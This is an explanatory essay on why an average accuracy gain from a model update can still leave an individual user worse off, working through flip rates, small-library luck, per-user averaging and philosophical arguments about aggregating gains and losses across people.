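# Why average accuracy gains do not reassure a single user: model updates, private unlabelled data and unequal costs of error

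## The argument that a better model can be worse for one person

Online photo libraries use a machine-learning model, a program trained on many example pictures, to give users' pictures tags such as "dog", "beach" or "passport", and the search box relies on these tags. From time to time the company replaces the model with a more accurate one. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to illustrate a problem with such replacements. Even if the tags improve on average across all users' images, one user may find that searches which used to work now bring up the wrong pictures. If different pictures are also mistagged after each update, she will come to trust the search less.

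An item's label is its correct answer. Developers train a model on labelled items and then measure its average accuracy, the share of correct predictions over a pooled test set drawn from many people. A model update replaces an old model with a new one that does the same task. The photo service stores a prediction for each picture, and a search for "dog" looks up these stored predictions. An update therefore affects the user's old pictures only when the company runs the new model on them and overwrites the stored predictions. Engineers call a complete re-run backfilling. It is expensive with billions of pictures, and Träuble and colleagues treat which pictures to re-run and which stored predictions to overwrite as separate decisions. The arithmetic below assumes the simplest policy, in which the company re-runs every picture and overwrites every stored prediction.

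### Four outcomes and one identity

A labelled picture is a positive flip if only the new model classifies it correctly, and a negative flip if only the old model does. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all items. The positive flip rate is calculated the same way.

These shares determine the change in accuracy. Write B for the share of items that both models get right, N for the negative flip rate and P for the positive flip rate. The old model's accuracy is B + N, because it was right on everything in those two groups. The new model's accuracy is B + P. Subtracting one from the other removes B:

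accuracy change = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

An accuracy figure thus fixes the gap between the two rates and leaves their size open. Suppose the old model was right on 80% of pictures and the new one is right on 82%. Here are two updates that fit:

| Share of all pictures | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 80% | 70% |
| Negative flips | 0% | 10% |
| Positive flips | 2% | 12% |
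| Wrong both times | 18% | 8% |
| Change in accuracy | +2 points | +2 points |

In a library of 1,000 pictures with exactly these rates, update A corrects 20 tags and breaks none. Update B corrects 120 and breaks 100. A company that publishes only accuracy would report the same improvement for both.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, so the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which is 18% here, or the old model's accuracy. A very accurate new model can therefore cause few negative flips, but only a perfect one is certain to cause none.

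Real updates fix some failures and break some successes at the same time. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, counted both when a neural search model called E5 replaced BM25, an established method that matches keywords. For 3,452 questions, they checked whether a relevant passage appeared among the top ten results. BM25 succeeded on 1,600 questions and E5 on 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 failures and broke 63 successes, for a net gain of 1,359. On a set of 648 financial questions, the same replacement fixed 165 and broke 38, roughly one broken for every four fixed.

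Answers can flip between right and wrong even when accuracy does not improve. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of identical design that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly between gains and losses, as they assume, replacing one model with the other turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong with no gain in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models compressed to make them cheaper to run. Accuracy usually changed by two percentage points or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip.

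Published flip rates can use different denominators. The 63 broken questions in the search experiment are 1.8% of all questions but 3.9% of those that BM25 had answered successfully, and Irankhah and Arif report the second figure. By that measure, update B in the table has a flip rate of 12.5%. Both denominators are valid, but the rate based on old successes is closer to what a user notices, since she can only miss an answer that she had before. The identity above holds only for the rate based on all items.

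The vocabulary developed over about five years. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) defined prediction churn as the share of items on which two successive models give different answers. They worried that needless changes disorient users and make an improvement hard to prove. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, so that every changed answer is a correction and ten labelled changes are enough to establish the gain. Churn can also be as high as 19%, with 10 corrections for every 9 new errors, and engineers must then label almost 1,000 changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrowed a term from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still supports older programs. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model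 also gets right, and their concern was for people, such as doctors, who have learned when to rely on a system. They also distinguished updates that are compatible with one user's expectations from updates that are compatible for everybody, and noted that developers with many users may find it too difficult to track each person. Yan and colleagues then measured negative flips in image classifiers and trained new models to produce fewer of them. Träuble and colleagues studied what to do with answers already stored, without changing how models are trained. The concern has since reached large language models. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), developers still judge new versions of these models almost entirely by average accuracy. Like Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, Sheng and Lu use the items that the old model got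 right as their denominator.

### What private and unlabelled data rule out

Most of this work assumes that somebody has labels, at least for a test set. The owner of the photo library never wrote down the correct tag for each picture, so there are no correct tags to check the old or new ones against. Träuble and colleagues add that the data are private, and give health data, photo collections and personal information as examples. They take privacy to mean that the provider cannot train on the data, collect feedback or observe the effects of its predictions. It therefore cannot fit the new model to this user's pictures, receives no corrections of wrong tags, and does not find out if the user searches for her passport, fails to find it and scrolls through four years of pictures instead.

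Even when a library is private in this sense, some software has to run each model over the pictures and store the results. Whoever controls that software can compare the old answers with the new ones and calculate the disagreement rate, the share of items on which they differ. Cormier and colleagues relied on the same fact when they noted that measuring churn requires no labels. But the disagreement rate mixes positive flips with negative ones. It also includes pictures on which one wrong tag replaces another, as when a dog tagged "cat" is retagged "fox". Träuble and colleagues assign no cost to these neutral flips, for simplicity, but concede that they might still disrupt other software that reads the tags.

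The provider also has labelled data from elsewhere, which in the experiments of Träuble and colleagues is mostly ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. To use this data to draw conclusions about the private library, they assume that a given picture would have the same correct label in either collection, even if the two contain different mixtures of pictures. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but even if it holds, the new model's errors could still fall on the kind of picture this user keeps.

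Commercial photo services are less cut off from their users than this. When Google announced changes to Ask Photos, a search mode in Google Photos that runs on its Gemini models, it wrote that users had asked for more photos, faster, on simple searches like "beach" or "dogs". It responded by building its older search into the new mode. Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use Ask Photos* (2026) reports that the company began adding a switch between the two kinds of search in March 2026, again citing feedback. Complaints continued, and by June Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* (2026) was collecting reports from users who said that a search they once found dependable now missed its target or returned irrelevant results.

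This example mixes a model update with changes to the speed and manner of searching, and these reports do not measure accuracy. It still shows that a provider of private photo storage can receive feedback, though the feedback is patchy. Complaints come from people who noticed a failure and bothered to write. A user who does not remember a picture will not complain that the search left it out, and the provider gets no count from these complaints of the searches that improved without comment.

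### Three claims in one argument

Träuble and colleagues present their case in two short passages, and several different claims are packed into them. They need different kinds of support, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

- (a) An average gain is compatible with a personal loss. Accuracy can rise over the pooled test set and fall on one person's items.
- (b) Without labels, nobody sees the loss. The provider has an average from other people's data and perhaps a disagreement rate, and neither reveals whether this person's answers got better or worse.
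- (c) A lost correct answer costs more than a gained one is worth.

Claim (a) is factual. Calculation can show that such a loss is possible, but measurement is needed to find out how often it happens. Claim (b) is about knowledge, and it is slightly too strong as worded, because the user sees the failures she runs into but doesn't know how many there are in total. Claim (c) is a value judgement. Experiments may show how people react to new errors, but how much weight a provider ought to give those reactions is a moral question.

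The original wording conflates (a) and (c). Träuble and colleagues observe that a better average is little consolation to a user whose own data got worse, and conclude that the costs of an update are asymmetric. This does not follow, because a user whose library drops from 80% correct tags to 75% is worse off even if she weighs every flip equally. Her complaint needs only (a). Unequal costs matter when the user's own accuracy has gone up and she would still rather have her old tags back. The photo-search passage fits this case as well as the first, because searches that used to work can fail even when more of the pictures in the library are tagged correctly than before.

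How unequal the costs must be depends on the update. Let the cost ratio r be the number of positive flips needed to make up for one negative flip. An update then leaves the user better off only if

positive flip rate > r × negative flip rate

Update A passes at any ratio because it breaks nothing. Update B passes only if r is below 1.2. It raises her accuracy by two points, but at a ratio of 2 its 10 losses per hundred pictures count as 20 against 12 gains, which leaves her worse off by the equivalent of eight corrected tags per hundred. So (c) can reverse the verdict on an update with many flips even if the user is only mildly attached to her old answers. For an update with few negative flips, such as the replacement of BM25 by E5 on the larger question set, the ratio would have to exceed 22 before the losses outweighed the gains.

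Much therefore depends on r, and Träuble and colleagues do not argue for any value of it. They write that the negative experience "may outweigh" the benefit of better predictions on other images, and they mention the erosion of trust. In building their Bayesian update rule, they refer to the "assumed larger penalty for negative flips" and try ratios of 2, 5 and 10, without asking which of these, if any, a user would choose. In an earlier paper, Yan and colleagues also began with a photo collection and remarked that every new mistake on old photos "feels like a step backward". That is a plausible account of how people feel, but it does not establish how many corrected photos would make up for one mistake.

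## What an average accuracy gain implies for one user

Arithmetic is enough to establish claim (a), that average accuracy can rise while one user ends up worse off. Such a loss depends on how many pictures the user has, what kind they are, how the company computes its average, and how much she minds losing a correct tag. In the examples below, as before, the company runs the new model on every picture and overwrites every stored prediction.

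### Luck in a small library

Suppose an update produces 6% positive flips and 4% negative flips, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. Suppose also that every photo in every library has the same 6% chance of a corrected tag and the same 4% chance of a broken one, independently of the other photos. A user with 50 photos can then expect three corrections and two new errors, a net gain of one correct tag, but many such users will do worse.

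The share of users who end up worse off depends on how many tags flip and how many of those flips are breakages. Each photo's tag has a 10% chance of flipping, so the binomial distribution gives the share of users with each number of flips. Each flip has a 4/10 probability of being a breakage. A user with three flips, for instance, ends up worse off if two or three of them are breakages, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all users who have a given number of flips and end up worse off.

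| Flipped tags out of 50 | Share of users | Chance that breakages outnumber corrections | Users worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 40.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 31.7% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 17.9% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 29.0% | 3.1% |
| 8 or more | 12.2% | 20.2% | 2.5% |

The last column adds up to about 25%, so about a quarter of users have fewer correct tags after the update, even though it is equally good for everybody in expectation. Another 17% have as many correct tags as before, and about 59% have more (figures are rounded).

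Such bad luck is rarer in larger libraries, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of photos while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. With 50 photos, the expected gain is one tag and the standard deviation is 2.2 tags. With 1,000 photos, the expected gain is 20 tags and the standard deviation is 10, so only about 2% of users end up worse off. This calculation assumes that photos flip independently, but real libraries contain many near-duplicates. If the 1,000 photos are 50 bursts of 20 almost identical shots, and each burst flips as a block, the chance of ending up worse off is again 25%.

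Luck of this kind makes individual results hard to interpret. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of carrying a phone's learned habits over to a new language model. It compared the old and new versions on film tags from 19 users with 92 to 251 films each. In one upgrade, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on average, with 15 users improving and three declining. The reported averages imply that about 7.6% of all tags went from right to wrong and 9.5% from wrong to right. If every user had faced those same odds, roughly five of the 19 would have declined by chance, so the three declines are no evidence that the odds differed between users.

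### A group that loses for a reason

Now suppose the losses do have a cause. The new model is better on digital photos and worse on scanned paper prints. Ninety per cent of users gain 3 points, and the 10% whose libraries consist of scans lose 5. If all libraries are the same size, the average change is

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = +2.2 points

Here a large library is no protection. The more scans a user has, the more closely her own result will approach the five-point loss.

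The loss could be far bigger without turning the average negative. If a share s of users lose L points each while the rest gain G, the average stays positive as long as L is less than G × (1 − s)/s, a limit that rises as s shrinks. For 10% of users and a gain of 3 points for the rest, the limit is 27 points. For 1% of users it is 297 points, which is more than accuracy can fall. Even if the old model got every picture in the libraries of that 1% right and the new model got every one wrong, the company would still measure an average gain of almost two points.

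### A few users with very large libraries

An accuracy figure normally gives each photo equal weight, so a person with many photos counts for more than a person with few. In a group of ten users, one might have 9,100 photos and gain 2 percentage points, while the other nine have 100 photos each and lose 4. The large library gains 182 correct tags and the small ones lose a total of 36, a net gain of 146 tags in 10,000 photos. The company would report an improvement of about 1.5 percentage points, although nine of the ten users are worse off.

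If the company instead averages the users' individual changes, it gets (2 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.4 points. The sign depends on whether each photo or each user gets equal weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes the same choice for classes of items, where micro averaging pools the counts and macro averaging gives each class the same weight.

Real data can be lopsided in this way. In the film data that Chen and colleagues used, one of the 20 users had tagged 3,190 films and accounted for 56% of all test items. They excluded this user from the main results, reported the case separately, and averaged over users so that a few long histories would not dominate.

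An average gain across people can mislead when researchers express each person's change as a percentage of the old score. If one person's score rises from 2% to 70%, for example, that 3,400% improvement is enough to cancel out 68 people who each lose half their accuracy. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined models that predict whether someone in a building would like to be warmer or cooler. An earlier study had reported that models built for groups of similar people beat a general-purpose model. In a data set of 20 people, Hirsch and colleagues found that accuracy improved by more than 500% for a few participants, and by as much as about 3,500%, because the general-purpose model had scored so badly on them. The median improvement was about 8% for two of the grouping methods and close to zero for two others. In a new data set of 72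 people, it was close to zero for all four.

If the company scores both models on the same photos, pooled accuracy can rise only if at least one user gains, because the pooled change is a weighted average of the users' changes. If the test set changes along with the model, pooled accuracy can rise while every user loses. For example, accuracy might fall from 90% to 88% on one user's easy pictures and from 60% to 58% on another's hard ones. If the old test set was half easy and half hard, and the new one is nine-tenths easy, measured accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) constructs a case in which a social network ranks one group of posts lower for each of two users, yet that group has the better average position when the two users' lists are pooled.

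### When a lost tag costs more than a gained one is worth

So far every flip has counted the same. At a cost ratio of r, the update pays only if the positive flip rate exceeds r times the negative flip rate. Subtracting the negative flip rate from both sides expresses this break-even condition in terms of the number that companies publish:

accuracy gain > (r − 1) × negative flip rate

At a cost ratio of 1, any gain is enough. At a ratio of 2, the gain must exceed the negative flip rate, and at a ratio of 3, it must exceed twice that rate.

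The update with 6% positive and 4% negative flips corrects 1.5 tags for every one it breaks, so it benefits users on average only if breaking a tag does less than 1.5 times as much harm as correcting one does good. If the harm is twice the benefit, a user with 50 photos can expect three units of benefit and four of harm. About 54% of users are then worse off, compared with 25% when flips count equally. This 54% includes users with more correct tags than before, who make up about 13% of all users. With this weighting, a larger library makes a net loss more likely, because the update does more harm than good on average and chance is less likely to reverse that. With 1,000 photos each, about 91% of users are worse off.

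Using a single ratio for all items is a simplification, since losing the tag on a passport photo matters more than losing the tag on one of many sunset photos. The right ratio also depends on the task. When a detector of malicious apps is updated, a negative flip can let through a threat that the detector previously caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should track such flips separately from the change in accuracy, because they can do disproportionate damage.

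### Measuring gains and losses user by user

To see how individual users fare, a company can report more than the average accuracy gain. *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (Divi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting the share of users who improve, the mean and median gain among those who do, and the mean and median loss among those who don't. It gives an example with invented figures for nine people whose phones predict the next character they will type. The method with the highest average raises accuracy from 76.8% to 79.3%, but only two users gain, by 25 and 23 points. The other seven lose between 1 and 8 points, with a median loss of 3. In the paper's tests of four real methods on image data split among ten simulated users, however, every method improved accuracy for every user. The example shows that average accuracy can rise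 while most users lose accuracy, but the tests give no sign that this happens often.

Other measures cover the users or groups with the lowest accuracy. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, includes the task of predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its text. It reports accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, for whom the model is less accurate than for about nine in ten reviewers. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) applies the same measure to 1,334 reviewers who were not in the training data. Another such measure, worst-group accuracy, is the lowest accuracy among several predefined groups.

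These measures show how accurate the model is for the worst-served people after an update, but not how much accuracy anyone lost. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 80% on scanned prints and rises from 75% to 78% on digital photos. Worst-group accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, even though the owners of the scans have lost five percentage points.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that worst-group accuracy becomes unreliable when there are many small groups, and suggests using several of the worst groups instead of one. Treating each user as a group makes the groups very numerous and very small. Under the update described earlier that treats everybody alike, the unluckiest of 1,000 users with 50 photos each would typically lose about six correct tags, or 12 percentage points of accuracy.

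Even each user's accuracy is an average over that person's items. One participant in the thermal-comfort data wanted no change on 225 of 231 occasions. A model trained on this person's own answers almost always predicted "no change". Hirsch and colleagues calculate that it was right 97% of the time and missed all six occasions when the participant wanted to be warmer or cooler.

All these measures of accuracy need labels from the people they describe. *WILDS* requires at least 75 reviews per reviewer in each part of its data, which is possible because reviewers provide the labels themselves as star ratings. Worst-group accuracy can require the label for two purposes. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses a version in which the label helps determine an item's group and is also used to check the prediction.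 Collecting labels is laborious when people do not already produce them. For their new data set, Hirsch and colleagues prompted participants seven times a day for four weeks and let them keep the Apple Watches they answered on. They collected an average of 110 usable answers per person.

Some measures can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but they don't measure accuracy. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents audits for models whose owners keep changing them, and concentrates on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer. An auditor can estimate this difference from the model's outputs, but it would not change if an update replaced correct positive answers in each group with the same number of incorrect positive answers.

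A controlled experiment on users would not provide the missing information either. In an A/B test, a company gives version A to some users and version B to others, and compares how often they click. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, points out that if half of the users click under each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. Except in special cases, no amount of such data can determine the share of people harmed, because nobody experiences both versions. The photo library is easier to assess because both models' answers are available for every picture and only the correct label is missing. The owner could supply it, and would need to check only the pictures whose tags had changed.

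### Which average applies to her?

If nobody checks those pictures, any estimate of how she fared has to come from other people's data, and it depends on which people are used. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different averages, and the data do not determine which average to use for her. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, recount a well-known example. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians.

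The owner of the photo library is in Alfred's position. Suppose that users gain 2.2 points on average, scanned prints lose 5, pictures of dogs gain 6, and her library consists of scanned prints of dogs. All three figures may be correct for their own groups, but if the company's test set contains no scanned prints of dogs, the company has no measurement that would show which figure to use for her. Even the 25% chance of a loss in the first example applied to her only because the example assumed that all users were alike.

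Narrowing the group to people as similar to her as possible still requires the analyst to decide which differences to ignore, because, as Roth and Tolbert note, a group that matches a person in every respect has nobody else in it. A favourable average in a narrow group also does not rule out harm to its members. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that a treatment can have a positive average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics and still, under fairly mild assumptions, be certain to harm some of them.

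Checking more groups cannot remove every loss. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, observes that for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. She is arguing against the claim that risk scores are fair if they are equally reliable within each group, but the observation also applies to updates. If an update makes even one correct tag wrong, the pictures with newly wrong tags form a group that the update only harms. A rule that no group may lose therefore bans all negative flips. A company that wants a weaker rule has to say which groups count and why.

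Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for many people at once. When two models often disagree substantially about the probability of an outcome, an analyst can use outcome data from the disputed cases to show that at least one model is wrong there and to correct it. Repeating this brings the two models' predictions close together and never makes either model less accurate. In their example, about 34,000 data points are enough to make the models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases. A photo company with a large labelled collection could use this procedure to find kinds of picture on which the old model was better. But Roth and Tolbert accept that more data cannot solve the problem for a single individual, and the company's labels would still come from other people's pictures.

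*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that every probability, even one that looks objective, depends on how the forecaster chooses to describe the case. On this view, forecasts should be judged by whether they are calibrated, meaning that they add up to the number of events that occur in a given set, and the company has not overlooked a uniquely correct probability for this user. Calibrated forecasts give the number of events without identifying them, so they are useful to someone who cares about all the events in the set equally, such as a company that values every user's tags alike. The user cares about the pictures in her own library, and nobody has checked the forecasts against that set. These calculations do not settle the moral question of whether she should accept the company's average anyway, as a reasonable bet made before anyone knew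 who would lose.

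## Whether an expected gain answers the user's complaint

When an update leaves a user worse off, the company's best answer is that the update was a good bet for her at the time. This is true if she knew nothing that set her apart from other users and weighs gains and losses equally. In the earlier example of an update that corrects 6% of tags and breaks 4%, a user with 50 photos could expect to gain one correct tag, despite a 25% chance of ending up worse off.

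The economist John Harsanyi turned this kind of bet into a test of moral judgement in papers of 1953 and 1955. Someone who wants to judge a policy impartially, Harsanyi proposed, should imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people it affects. If the policy gives n people utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the imagined gamble is worth

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is average utility, so a rational and impartial observer prefers the policy with the highest average. The 1955 paper reaches a similar result without the gamble. If individual and social preferences all obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

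Harsanyi's observer averages what people get out of a policy, whereas the company averages over photos. In the earlier group of ten users, where one huge library gained and nine small ones lost, an observer with a one-in-ten chance of being each person expects to gain 14.6 correct tags but lose 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. Choosing between these measures requires comparing what a correct tag is worth to different people. Amartya Sen raised the deeper objection that utilities inferred from choices between gambles need not measure how well off anyone is, so their sum may not measure total well-being.

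Welfare economists have two tests for a change that helps some people and hurts others. Under the Pareto test, a change passes only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If 1,000 users with 50 photos each receive the update, about 250 lose out, so the update fails. Ng notes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse Pareto optimality without comparing one person's utility with another's, but need such comparisons for questions of distribution. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939, under which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. If a tag is worth the same to everybody, the update passes, because the winners would still be about 1,000 tags ahead after compensating the losers.

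The Kaldor–Hicks test does not require anyone to compensate the losers, and it is hard to see why a user who is worse off should be consoled by compensation she never receives. When users' data is private and unlabelled, even a company willing to pay could not pay the right people, because it cannot tell who lost.

The good-bet reply applies the Pareto test before anyone knows the outcome. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, one should choose an option if, at that point, it offers every person a higher expected utility than any alternative. The update meets this condition for all 1,000 users, including the 250 who will lose.

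### What repetition adds

A photo service updates its model many times, so a user's good and bad luck should average out. After 16 updates with the same odds, a user with 50 photos can expect 16 more correct tags, with a standard deviation of about 8.9. Only about 3% of users end up with fewer correct tags than they started with.

This reply works only if the first model is mediocre. Each update adds two points of accuracy but still breaks 4% of all tags, so the last model must be wrong on at least 4%. Sixteen such updates are possible only if the first model was right on 64% of photos or fewer. A service that starts at 80% has room for eight, after which about 9% of users are still below their starting point. Estimates of the share of users left worse off treat the updates as independent, but a broken tag cannot break again until a later update repairs it, so the true shares would be lower.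 Users who come out ahead over 16 updates also experience some bad ones, since on average four of the 16 leave a user with fewer correct tags than she had before that update.

For a user whose pictures are systematically different, repeated updates make a loss more likely. Suppose the odds are reversed for her, so that each update breaks 6% of her tags and corrects 4%. After one update, she has a 59% chance of having fewer correct tags than she started with, and after 16 the chance is about 96%. Her gains and losses could still balance out if each update hurt a different kind of picture, but the company would need labels for many kinds of picture to show that this happens.

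### Whether one person's gain can offset another's loss

An appeal to repetition is persuasive because the same person receives the gains and the losses. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of better ones later, but when a policy harms one person and benefits another, the person harmed gets nothing in return. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. A user who loses two correct tags and gains three is compensated within her own library, but if her library consists of scanned prints and loses five points of accuracy, the three points everyone else gains do not compensate her.

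Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be, but he gave them no probabilities to work with and concluded that they would protect themselves against the worst position. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anybody who always guarded against the worst case could never cross a street. Rawls meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, which do not include a photo service. The point about separate persons does not depend on the argument about worst cases.

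Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) rejects any adding up of losses across people. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. If the five die, nobody suffers five deaths, just as many people's mild headaches do not give anybody a migraine. If someone tells the single patient that five deaths are worse than one, he can reasonably ask "Worse for whom?" A user can ask the same about an average gain of 2.2 points when some users gain three points and others lose five, since no user gains 2.2 points.

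Taurek could still accept many updates. In another of the paper's cases, a volcano threatens an island, and a coast guard captain must choose between rescuing a large group in the north and a few people in the south. If the islanders share the ship and none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree in advance to send it to the larger group, because this gives each of them the best chance of rescue. They can agree to this without adding up lives. Subscribers to a photo service who all face the same odds could accept an update for the same reason.

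The agreement breaks down if a minority lives permanently in the south, because those people can see that the policy is worth less to them. Taurek considers whether other public decisions might make up the difference in the long run, but despairs of finding "a clear line of argument in this mare's nest". The owner of scanned prints is in the same position as this minority, though she may not know it.

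Critics think Taurek's refusal to count goes too far. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, argues that numbers are always morally relevant and may sometimes be decisive. Sanders points out that Taurek would have to toss a coin even between one person and ten billion. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view also leads to inconsistent choices.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects Taurek's claim that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, an outsider may make the same choice for him. Parfit argues that the man may give his arm extra weight because it is his, but an outsider has no such justification. By the same reasoning, a user may care more about her own tags than about everyone else's, but the company is not entitled to share her preference.

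T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, published in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also compares people one at a time, but it gives more guidance than a coin toss. On this view, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people may object only on their own behalf, so they cannot pool small complaints to outweigh a large one, and they must withdraw an objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more. The scan owner can complain of losing five points, while anyone else can complain only of missing out on three if the company keeps the old model. Her objection therefore stands, even though nine users in ten would benefit, and the company should leave her old tags alone or find an update that hurts her less.

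Contractualists get into difficulty when many people have smaller but still substantial claims. In a case of Parfit's, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can extend Blue's life to 70, or let everyone, Blue included, live to 35. Blue has the strongest individual claim, so a strict contractualist must give her the extra 40 years, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong. A strict contractualist would also have to reject an update that lowers one user's accuracy by five points and raises every other user's by four.

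### Complaints before and after the outcome

When a policy is risky, contractualists must decide whether to assess complaints before or after anyone knows the outcome. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the choice with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the cases in detail:

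| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint before the outcome | Strongest complaint after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child independently has a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

If complaints are assessed after the outcome is known, vaccine 1 is best, because some child dies under each of the others. Frick assesses them beforehand and prefers vaccine 2. Rüger explains the reasoning with a scale where full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child 8, and vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared about only one child, whichever child it was, would therefore choose vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 is different because nobody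 could tell the 1,000 known children that it was in their interest.

An update that gives every user the same odds resembles vaccine 2. Before the outcome is known, each user expects to gain one correct tag and has no complaint. Afterwards, the unluckiest of 1,000 users with 50 photos each has lost about six, but if the update had been withheld, the luckiest would have missed out on about eight. If lost and gained tags count equally, the strongest complaint is against withholding the update, so the update passes both before and after the outcome. If a lost tag counted for more than about 1.3 times as much as a gained one, the update would fail after the outcome.

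If everybody knows whose pictures the update will harm, the update resembles vaccine 3, and the scan owner has a strong complaint at either time, but usually nobody knows. Rüger describes a variant of vaccine 3 in which doctors have tested the children and know that exactly 1,000 will die, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. As far as anyone can tell, each child again has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's approach permits the vaccine. Rüger objects that losing a list of names cannot make such a difference.

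Another of Rüger's cases makes the objection more vivid. A villain has locked 26 hostages in opaque boxes, one of them weaker than the rest, and a bystander must choose where the villain shoots. If the villain shoots at the weak box, the person inside dies and the others are unharmed. If he shoots at the 25 strong boxes, broken glass disfigures the people inside, leaving them at 9.5 on the scale. Nobody knows who is in the weak box. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under Frick's approach the bystander should let one person die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. If the boxes were transparent, the bystander should instead protect the person in the weak one.

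Frick does limit the appeal to ignorance. Going ahead is justifiable when a test to identify the doomed children would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend. In the photo case, the missing information may cost little to obtain. The company may have found that its new model does worse on scanned prints, and the user knows that her library is full of them. Neither can identify her as a likely loser without the other's information, but the company could fix this by publishing its results for each kind of picture. If it has those results but withholds them, it can't defend the update by saying nobody knew who would lose.

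*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by ignorance of the outcome. Once an ordinary classifier has been trained and the pictures exist, its answers are already fixed. A user who seems to lose by bad luck was therefore going to lose from the moment the company chose the new model. If only objective chance can weaken a complaint, hers is weakened very little, because little chance remains by the time of release.

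If complaints keep their full strength however unlikely the harm was, they can forbid too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who is walking his dog when a faultless driver kills him. Bob loses more than he ever gained from cars, so his complaint seems to forbid driving, and similar complaints would forbid almost every useful activity in a large population. In 1998 Scanlon favoured judging complaints after the outcome, but he has since moved away from that position. Yet once contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, according to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, while the rest would prohibit all action if people applied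 them to everyday risks.

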